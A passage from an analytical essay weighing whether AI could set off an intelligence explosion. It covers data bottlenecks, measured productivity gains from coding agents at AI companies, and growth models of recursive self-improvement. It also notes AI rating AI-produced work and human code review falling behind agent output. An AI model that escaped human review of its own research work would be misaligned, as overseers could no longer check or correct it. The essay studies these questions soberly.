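If researchers did find the method, Davidson's four months of recordings by 1,000 people would provide about 300 years of experience per job. For a job that takes a person two years to learn, that would be enough even if the AI needed 150 times as much experience as a person.

That leaves a wide margin for error, but current models would far exceed it. If they needed 100,000 times a person's experience to learn a job, the low end of Davidson's estimate for text, they would need 200,000 years of recordings, or 600,000 people recording for four months. The comparison is rough, since most of that text teaches general knowledge rather than one job. It still shows that the plan depends on the new learning method and would not work with existing ones.

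AI systems would also have to be able to learn from the recordings. Transformer reports that raw footage of experts at work is probably too unstructured for current methods. Davidson expects the new method to cope with messy data, as people do. But trainees also learn by trying things and hearing what went wrong, which they can't do by watching recordings of someone else, so AI systems would probably still need some practice on the job afterwards.

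### Better data than people can provide

Davidson grants that a shortage of human data would slow AI's self-improvement in two ways. He calls the first the human-quality ceiling. Developers have improved their data mostly by extracting what people already know. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Once a model is better than the best experts, their examples no longer help, and AI has to construct better ones itself.

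AlphaZero produced its own training data in chess. Its search found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, and the network then learned to choose those moves without searching. A language model could similarly think about a problem for a long time and then train to reach the same answer quickly. Experts can also keep helping for a while, because they can write and check problems they cannot solve. But long thinking uses computing power, and it improves the data only if it reliably gives better answers. In chess, the result of each game corrected the search's mistakes. Reed's objection about scoring still applies to any subject without such a correction.

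Davidson adds that developers' data is already close to the ceiling in many areas. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the ceiling may not matter much. This is a useful test, but it requires data-quality figures that companies don't publish.

Newly invented techniques cause the other slowdown, which Davidson calls a paradigm tax. Today's models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. They would have learned much less from the original paper alone. If AI invents a replacement, no such writing will exist, so AI could match human researchers on existing techniques and then fall behind them on the ones it had just invented.

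AI could write the missing tutorials on a new technique itself. This might not work well, since Kang and colleagues found that their machine-written textbooks were good training data only when mixed with human text, and a new technique would have no human text to mix in. But AI could also run programs that use the technique and keep the ones that work, a check Kang and colleagues did not apply to their textbooks. The lack of human text should therefore hinder AI less in writing code than in judging which ideas are promising.

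A method that learned from as few examples as a person would remove this tax, but Davidson expects one only late in the process. A reader commenting on his essay asks whether an intelligence explosion might be difficult or impossible before AI reaches roughly human sample efficiency. This is probably the weakest point in his argument, because he relies on the explosion to produce efficient learning, but inefficient learning makes the explosion hard to start. Davidson thinks the tax slows each step without stopping progress from accelerating. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (November 2026), he still held that data bottlenecks would not stop an explosion.

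### Waiting for firms to share their data

Even if Reed is right on every point, his argument only delays superintelligence until AI works in the real economy. He suggests that an AI company could get around established firms by building its own factories and having the workers wear cameras. The argument also does little to support the claim that data accumulates linearly. If the number of AI systems at work doubled every year, the experience they gathered could double too. Some delays would remain, since a two-year project takes two years to show its results. Reed also notes that jobs may change as AI takes over parts of them, which would make older records less useful.

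How long the wait lasts therefore depends partly on whether firms let AI companies learn from their work. Reed thinks firms with valuable records have far more bargaining power than they realise.

Even the high prices that Davidson expects AI companies to pay may not persuade firms to sell their data. In his example, Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the holdout takes $4 because it has become the scarce resource. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, less than the $2 they made before. If all three sell, at least one gets $3 or less and would do better by holding out for $4. No arrangement is stable, although all three firms would gain from an equal split.

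A contract that takes effect only if every firm signs would solve this problem. A firm that refused would stay at $1 instead of gaining $4, so it would do better to accept an equal share, $3. Such contracts are easier to arrange among three firms than among thousands, and competition authorities might object to them. Davidson isn't sure how realistic the example is.

He is less worried about the law. Firms already share sensitive data with cloud providers under standard agreements, and an AI company could train a model inside a firm's own systems so that the data never leaves. He still expects significant delays in heavily regulated industries, so hospitals and banks would be among the last places where AI learned the work, however good its learning method was.

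## What better tools and faster experiments have added

AI companies can also speed up progress without new data or broader skills by doing research faster. If agents can write code in an hour that used to take a week, researchers can test more ideas in a year, and some of those ideas will lead to better models. Agents already do much of this coding at the leading companies. It is harder to say how much this has sped up AI progress, because most published figures count code and tasks rather than improvements in models.

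### From an idea to a tested result

Suppose a researcher thinks that a change to the training method would help models learn from fewer examples. She has to design a test, write the code, try the change on small models, analyse the results, repeat the test on a larger model and get her code into the company's main codebase. The times in this table are invented, but they show which steps agents shorten:

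| Step | Without agents | With agents | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the idea and design the test | 2 days | 2 days | Judgement |
| Write and debug the code | 8 days | 1 day | Explaining the task |
| Train small models | 5 days | 4 days | Computing power |
| Analyse the results | 3 days | 1 day | Deciding what to believe |
| Train a larger model | 10 days | 8 days | Computing power |
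| Review and merge the code | 2 days | 2 days | Human reviewers |
| Total | 30 days | 18 days | |

Coding becomes eight times faster, but the whole project only about 1.7 times faster. Training takes slightly less time because agents can tune the code to use the chips better and restart a run that crashes overnight.

Debugging may be where agents save the most time. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

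Agents also let one researcher pursue several ideas at once, but testing each idea requires chips. In the table, a test takes 15 days of training without agents and 12 with them. If the company's chips were already busy around the clock, it could test only 25% more ideas a year, however quickly its agents wrote the code. To test more, it would have to buy more chips, or use better judgement to design smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner.

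Anthropic has tried to measure whether Claude's judgement is improving. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had chosen a poor next step, and asked several models to suggest one. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview, which came about five months later. Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had gone wrong, so the figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than the staff. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from one model to the next is some evidence of improvement, though the judge was also Claude.

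Better tools can speed up the production of training data too. If agents halved the week that a Mechanize engineer spends on each training environment, the engineer would finish about 100 a year instead of 50, but the total would still grow linearly. It would grow exponentially only if agents kept cutting the time or the company kept hiring. In Interconnects in March 2026, Lambert made a similar point about research, describing gains in infrastructure as fixed improvements in the rate and scale of experiments.

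### What the AI companies report

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Some of the additional code also does work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so the fixes made its software more reliable but didn't save it four years of an engineer's time.

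Staff estimates of their own productivity are closer to what we want to know. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous work). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leading" the work, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February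 and 26% in August, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, where an AI would by itself find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy the solution.

The index is based on Slack messages and other internal records, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-produced work and the lack of a standard method.

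Even if every rating is right, the jump from under 1% to 26% could come from a much smaller change in ability, because the index counts how many tasks pass a threshold. Suppose Claude had to complete 90% of a task to count as leading it. If it completed 85% of every task in February and 95% in August, the index would go from 0 to 100%, even though Claude's part of the work had grown by only about an eighth. The index also doesn't show whether the tasks Claude leads are the ones that limit the pace of research.

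OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), the automated researcher could set its own questions and would need less supervision than the intern.

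"Can carry out" doesn't mean that the system usually succeeds. OpenAI later estimated that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. OpenAI has also published figures on how many workdays' worth of tasks its researchers give to agents. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that these figures measure how much work OpenAI delegates, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

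### Twice as many changes to review

Outsiders can't observe most of what happens inside AI companies, but they have measured what similar tools do for programmers elsewhere. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity within a year using AI. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

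Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Part of that rise might have happened without AI, so He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and most of the gain came later, as developers used it more.

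The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods underestimate an effect that grows with use. They also could not separate the effect of better models from that of practice. When they added a fictitious model release to the analysis, in a month without a real one, it appeared to raise output as much as the real releases did.

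Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But nobody measured how much the additional code achieved, and the company was unusually well suited to AI, with no spending limits and many new codebases. In codebases started before 2022, the gain was only 12% and not statistically significant, compared with 44% in newer ones.

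The company also ran short of reviewers. Pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Automatic reviewers took over much of the checking. The company did not later undo a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That figure would not capture slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

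Organisations that develop AI may face the same problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those that did. That difference disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. The review rate was below 30% for people who run fleets of agents, but it had been only about 50% for the same group in early 2024, before they had such agents.

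Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck there too, and it now has Claude check every proposed change. In a test on old code, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai, which makes it useful to human reviewers but far from able to replace them.

### Much more code, slightly more software

Pull requests are still an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the gains through to finished software, using GitHub data on more than 100,000 developers and records of their AI use between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many developers from the same year might have been using AI privately.

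The gains shrank at almost every step from writing code to releasing software:

| Output | After adopting AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases, which people often quote together, are not quite comparable. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, because those agents cannot release software themselves. Without them, commits rose by 140%, which is still far more than 30%.

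The number of new apps rose in three of four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a formula that combines code with the human work that comes after it. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, it is

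output = (½ × code^ρ + ½ × human work^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where both inputs start at 1 and ρ depends on how easily one can replace the other. Their estimate implies that ρ is −3, which means that more code is a very poor substitute for human work. If the amount of code doubles and human work stays the same, output rises by 21%. If code increases tenfold, output rises by 26%, and no amount of code could raise it further.

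This is a tighter limit than Amdahl's law, which is the same formula with ρ set to −1 and would let output double. One possible reason is that Amdahl's law assumes people spend the time they save on the remaining steps, and many developers may have spent it writing more code. According to Eastwood, Demirer advises companies to move people to later stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. If Demirer is right, companies could get more out of today's AI just by reorganising.

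These results may not carry over to AI research. The data leave out software that companies use only internally, which includes most research code. AI companies also run experiments to learn which training methods work, and they can do that without the public downloading anything. The main limits on this work are more likely to be computing power and judgement than finding users.

### How a 52-fold gain fits with a small one

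Anthropic's most dramatic figure comes from a test it repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

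The 52-fold figure measures the speedup of one program, not of Claude's research. It also depends on how inefficient the original program was. If the starting code used 1% of a chip's capacity, a 52-fold gain would take it to 52%. A company's real training code might already use 40%, in which case even perfect tuning would make it only 2.5 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a real-world training speedup and considers it more useful for comparing models with one another and with people.

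A 2.5-fold saving would let the company do 2.5 times as much training on the same chips, but it would not make AI progress 2.5 times as fast. The computing power used to train leading models has been growing about fivefold a year, so the saving would equal about seven months of that growth, and the company could make it only once.

Anthropic's assessment of its overall pace was much more modest than its figures for single tasks. In July 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" and was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. This conclusion is compatible with Claude leading 26% of the work in August, if people still did the parts that determined the pace.

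Estimates differ on how much faster staff would have to work to double the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would require a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean working about 40 times as fast, and argues that around 5 times would be enough.

A small difference in assumptions could produce this large disagreement. Under Amdahl's law, doubling the overall pace would take a 40-fold speedup in staff work if that work made up 51% of the total, but only a fivefold speedup if it made up 63%. The first figure is so high because, with a 51% share, even an unlimited speedup in staff work would barely more than double the pace. Nobody has measured the share precisely enough to choose between these figures.

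METR estimates that progress at Anthropic sped up 1.9-fold, with most of the increase probably due to AI. If "most" means more than half, AI alone raised the pace to between 1.45 and 1.9 times the earlier rate, though the margin of error around the central estimate is wide. Anthropic's July conclusion was about an earlier model and a different test, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Together, they suggest that tools have sped up progress, but by far less than the amount of code would imply.

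### Faster engineering, familiar models

People inside the companies expect more than this. In his October 2026 essay, Lambert writes that top researchers often tell him AI will be better than them at their jobs within a few years. He thinks they are extrapolating from how quickly models have improved at engineering, where he too expects rapid progress.

Lambert expects this partly because much of the engineering is easy to score. A computer can measure how many tokens a chip processes per second or how much an answer costs, so agents can try thousands of changes and keep the ones that help. Companies have already cut the cost of running a model by 10 to 30% after announcing its price, and Lambert expects agents to bring this cost close to the minimum the chips allow. He expects much of the near-term progress to come from running existing kinds of models for longer on each problem, which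 becomes affordable as costs fall.

But he thinks the easy savings will all be made within a few years. Designing chips and models together could then improve efficiency by further orders of magnitude, though more slowly. On this view, the near-exponential fall in costs would eventually slow to the pace of hardware development.

Lambert doubts that these gains will make models different in kind, and his March essay in Interconnects helps to explain why. He wrote that AI would make the industry much better at "hill climbing", or improving a known method step by step. But he worried that it would not produce the new methods needed for abilities such as continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release. If he is right, faster experiments will mostly produce better versions of today's specialist models.

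Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude does this kind of work well. This is a good reason to expect progress to continue without new ideas. It is a weaker answer to Lambert, because the question is whether that kind of progress leads to general superintelligence.

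Anthropic also reports an experiment in which agents came up with their own ideas while studying how well a weak model could supervise a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-sized models. The agents had done very well at improving one score, as Lambert would predict.

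Yet Lambert's own forecast gives some reason to expect new methods sooner. If one in a hundred radical ideas works and a team can test 20 a year, it will find a good one about every five years. If better tools let the team test 40, it will find one about every two and a half years, even if AI never has a good idea itself. Lambert grants that agents have made research much easier, and says that good ideas are becoming more valuable than good execution. His conclusion therefore requires promising ideas to be scarce, or too expensive to test even with better tools. The expense is a plausible obstacle for a new way of learning, which might show its advantages only in a very large training run.

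## Whether gains in AI research compound

Making AI researchers more productive sets off an explosion only if each improvement in AI shortens the time to the next one, so that the growth rate keeps rising. Suppose the efficiency of AI software doubles every 12 months, and better tools cut that to six. If the tools then stop improving, every later doubling also takes six months, so growth is faster but still exponential.

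A one-time speed-up could still be enormous. Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that research at ten times the human pace would produce a decade's progress every year, even if the shape of the curve of progress over time never changed.

### When a loop sustains itself

Economists often model research with a formula that Chad Jones proposed in 1995. For AI, it becomes

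yearly gain in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, or how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power, L is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how much harder ideas get to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, δ × L^λ / A^β, which stays constant only if L^λ and A^β rise by the same factor. When effort doubles, efficiency must therefore rise by a factor of 2^(λ/β). The ratio λ/β, called r, is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once.

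Once AI does all the research, halving the computing power a model needs to run doubles research effort, because the same chips can run twice as many copies. Growth in efficiency is exponential only if r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort, is exactly 1. The growth rate rises over time if r is 1.3 and falls if r is 0.7.

If β is set to 1, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, which is about 0.81 times when r is 1.3 and 1.23 times when r is 0.7:

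| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 12 months | 9.7 months | 1.8 months | 4.7 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 14.8 months | 78 months | 30 years |

Other values of β change these times but not whether they shrink or lengthen. The last row shows why machines able to design better machines would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, though I. J. Good thought they "unquestionably" would. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has taken ever more research effort.

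The version in which A is efficiency describes a growing number of equally clever researchers, which Ord calls a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter. But if extra copies mostly repeat one another's ideas, as Lambert expects, λ is small and so is r.

### Estimates of r

When growth is steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort has roughly tripled each year, because AI companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. They assume that efficiency also tripled each year, which puts r at 1, exactly on the threshold.

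They list several other estimates of efficiency growth. Keeping their figure for effort, these give very different values of r:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, largest models | 0.83 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1 |
| 3.5-fold | All of training | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All of training | 2.1 |

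The growth of research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort has grown fivefold a year instead of threefold, an estimated r of 1 falls to 0.68. Estimates of r that measure effort by the number of published papers have central values above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but their margins of error are large and extend to both sides of 1, so these data don't justify confidence that r is above or below it.

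### Experiments need chips

AI researchers would have to test their ideas, and better software doesn't add any chips. Davidson sets out this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) before disputing it. He uses the kind of formula that Demirer and colleagues later applied to code and human work:

pace of progress = (½ × computing power^ρ + ½ × AI labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

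Suppose both inputs start at 1, ρ is −0.2 and computing power stays fixed. A thousandfold increase in AI labour then raises the pace about tenfold. As labour grows without limit, its term shrinks towards zero and leaves (½)^(−5), so the pace can never rise more than 32-fold. Economists' estimates of ρ in other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the increase to between about 2-fold and 100-fold. An estimate for American manufacturing, −0.4, gives a limit of about 6-fold.

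The pace would then fall below that limit, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while effective effort could no longer rise. If β is 1, efficiency would grow linearly, gaining the same amount every year.

Fixed computing power could also stop acceleration much earlier, by lowering the effective r. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If research effort depends on labour and computing power in proportion to what companies spend on each, and each can partly substitute for the other, then doubling labour alone raises effort by a third of a doubling. An r of 1.3 would then have the effect of an r of 0.43, and acceleration would continue only if r were above 3, which is far higher than any estimate in the table.

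Davidson's best reply is that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for the experiments that research depends on. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability, so both inputs to research grow together. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. Davidson counters that training runs grew faster than the supply of chips over the previous decade, so the world could run fewer such experiments, yet algorithms kept improving.

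He also argues that the economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and where the number of workers grew but their intelligence did not. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best. He thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0. The difference matters little at first, since with ten times as much labour the pace rises 2.8-fold at −0.2 and 3.2-fold at 0.

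These are good reasons to distrust the 30-fold figure, but they don't show that r stays above 1. In his 2026 Forethought essay, Davidson considers whether many algorithmic advances work well only because companies keep training larger models. If progress would be half as fast with constant computing power, r would also halve, which he thinks could "very plausibly" block an explosion. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, in which most of the measured gains depended on scale, make this a serious possibility. In 2025 Davidson gave a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year, despite limited chips.

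### Lambert's complexity brake

Lambert also expects growing complexity to slow AI research, even if chips are plentiful. In Interconnects he quotes Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who argued that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. Allen called this the "complexity brake" and cited, among other evidence, the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patent counts are weak evidence about AI because they also depend on the law and on what companies choose to patent.

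Greenblatt summarizes Lambert's view as being that the difficulty of scaling up computing power cancels the gains from better tools, so progress feels linear. Suppose better tools would make each doubling of efficiency take 20% less time than the last, but scarcer chips make it take 25% more. The two effects cancel (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), so efficiency keeps doubling at regular intervals. Progress then looks linear on Epoch's index but exponential in METR's time horizons.

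Lambert found the summary incomplete because it left out how complex AI systems have become. He writes in Interconnects that the best systems used to be little more than a model's parameters, but now also need tools, more complex software to run the model, and products built around it. A change to one part can cause problems in another, so each improvement takes more work.

In the growth model, rising complexity is one reason ideas get harder to find, so an estimate of r from past data already includes the complexity developers have faced. Complexity would therefore lower r below that estimate only if it became a bigger obstacle than it has been. Lambert may be right that it will, but he offers no measurement. A reader replied under his post that AI is particularly good at tedious engineering work and should cope well with complicated systems, which would leave ideas and computing power as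 the bottlenecks.

### The shortest possible cycle

Even with an r above 1, doublings cannot keep getting shorter forever, because developers need time to design, train and test a new model before it can contribute to the next. Without that limit, the twentieth doubling in the example with an r of 1.3 would take about a week, and all later ones together would take about another month.

Ord calls the time one loop takes the generation time, and shows that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. He thinks it very probably can't. Improving the software around a model may take seconds, but improving pretraining takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. The quick loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon.

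If the generation time has a minimum and each generation improves by the same percentage, growth accelerates for a while and then continues exponentially at a faster rate. If efficiency doubled every month, for example, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. That would fall short of a mathematical singularity but still contradict the sceptics' prediction of slow progress. Ord expects growth to flatten eventually, and lists training data among the things that could limit it.

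### Constant and growing handicaps

Davidson claims that data problems would slow an explosion without ending its acceleration. This depends on every step becoming harder by roughly the same proportion. Suppose the first step takes 12 months and each later step takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The total approaches 12 / (1 − 0.7), or 40 months. If every step takes 50% longer, the first takes 18 months and the total approaches 60 months, but each step still takes 0.7 times as long as the one before.

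The result changes if the handicap itself grows by half at each step. The ratio between steps becomes 0.7 × 1.5, or 1.05, so each step takes longer than the last:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No handicap | 12 months | 8.4 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Constant handicap of 50% | 18 months | 12.6 | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| Handicap growing by half each step | 18 months | 18.9 | 19.8 | 20.8 |

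Davidson's claim therefore holds if the handicap stays constant or grows slowly, by up to about 43% a step in this example (1/0.7). With a weaker loop, where each step took 0.81 times as long as the last, growth of about 23% a step would be enough to stop the acceleration.

Nobody has measured how the handicap changes. It could shrink, because better learning methods would reduce the need for data, or it could grow, if AI's work becomes harder to check as it moves further beyond what people understand. Davidson expects the handicap to stay constant because human data is equally absent at every step above human level, but that doesn't show that replacing that data is equally hard at every step.

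The start of a constant handicap could also be mistaken for the end of acceleration. If the handicap began at the third step, the steps would take 12, 8.4, 8.8, 6.2 and 4.3 months. Someone who saw only the first three might conclude that progress had stopped speeding up.

### Whether the present loop is strong enough

People still do much of AI research, so whether gains compound depends for now on how much each improvement in AI adds to the total research effort. Figures from Cunningham and colleagues, who measure AI ability with Epoch's index, imply that doubling software efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, growth sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, or raise research productivity by about 15% per point.

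They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 4.5 points raise productivity by only about half. They conclude that the feedback loop is probably too weak to sustain acceleration without more chips or researchers, but that it is getting stronger.

The conclusion depends heavily on r. With the tenfold estimate of efficiency growth, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the loop would already exceed. With an r of 0.68, the threshold rises to more than 22%. The 9% may also be too high, because it comes partly from people's estimates of their own productivity. Two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, called the calibration "very loose" in a July note for METR (2026) and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

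Naam (2026) is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, although he still expects very rapid progress. Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply a factor of only about 1.7 (15/9). Naam credits their model for his chart of the loop's strength, so the disagreement is probably about the model's inputs.

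Naam also uses OpenAI's chart of how well its agents do on real research tasks. He reads the results as flat between January and July 2026, which suggests that better models were adding little to research. The chart is more relevant than a benchmark because its tasks come from the work that the loop would have to speed up. But it covers a short period that ended just before OpenAI's researchers began using agents much more. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the median researcher's daily spending on agents stayed near $150 into July and reached about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

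OpenAI's later estimate that success on two- to four-hour tasks doubled between March and October is better evidence against a lasting plateau than spending, which doesn't show that the agents achieved more. But the estimate doesn't refute Naam's claim about the loop, because OpenAI could have achieved the improvement with more computing power and human work.

Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic and thinks the argument rests on many assumptions. He also doubts the answer matters much in practice, because he expects AI to be far beyond people in most or all respects by 2040 either way. His forecast assumes that AI will become broadly capable, which the sceptics question.

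Ord's analysis gives a reason to be cautious about all these estimates. They describe the loop's present strength, but an explosion depends on how that strength changes as AI improves. The loop could strengthen or weaken enough to reverse a conclusion based on its strength today.

### Acceleration in a few fields

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. A self-sustaining loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI research could accelerate even if progress in most other abilities did not.

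Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes 0.81 times as long as the last. If each doubling also adds 10% less to broad abilities than the one before, those abilities still improve at an increasing rate, because the rate is multiplied by 0.9 / 0.81, or about 1.1, each time. If each doubling adds 25% less, the multiplier is about 0.9, and broad progress slows even as AI research speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data in other fields could cause the gains in broad abilities to shrink like this. The sceptics can therefore accept an explosion in software efficiency and still deny that it would lead to general superintelligence.

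Money could connect the two kinds of ability, because more capable AI earns more revenue, which companies can spend on chips and on data from other fields. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also describes loops in which AI designs better chips or, with robots, builds more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback between fields of research with feedback from economic growth. In its simple simulation, complete automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years.

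They find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. But the sceptics argue that AI cannot do so because it lacks the data. Even if revenue paid for the missing data, this economic loop would run much more slowly than one inside a data centre, because companies would have to sell their products, build factories and record work.
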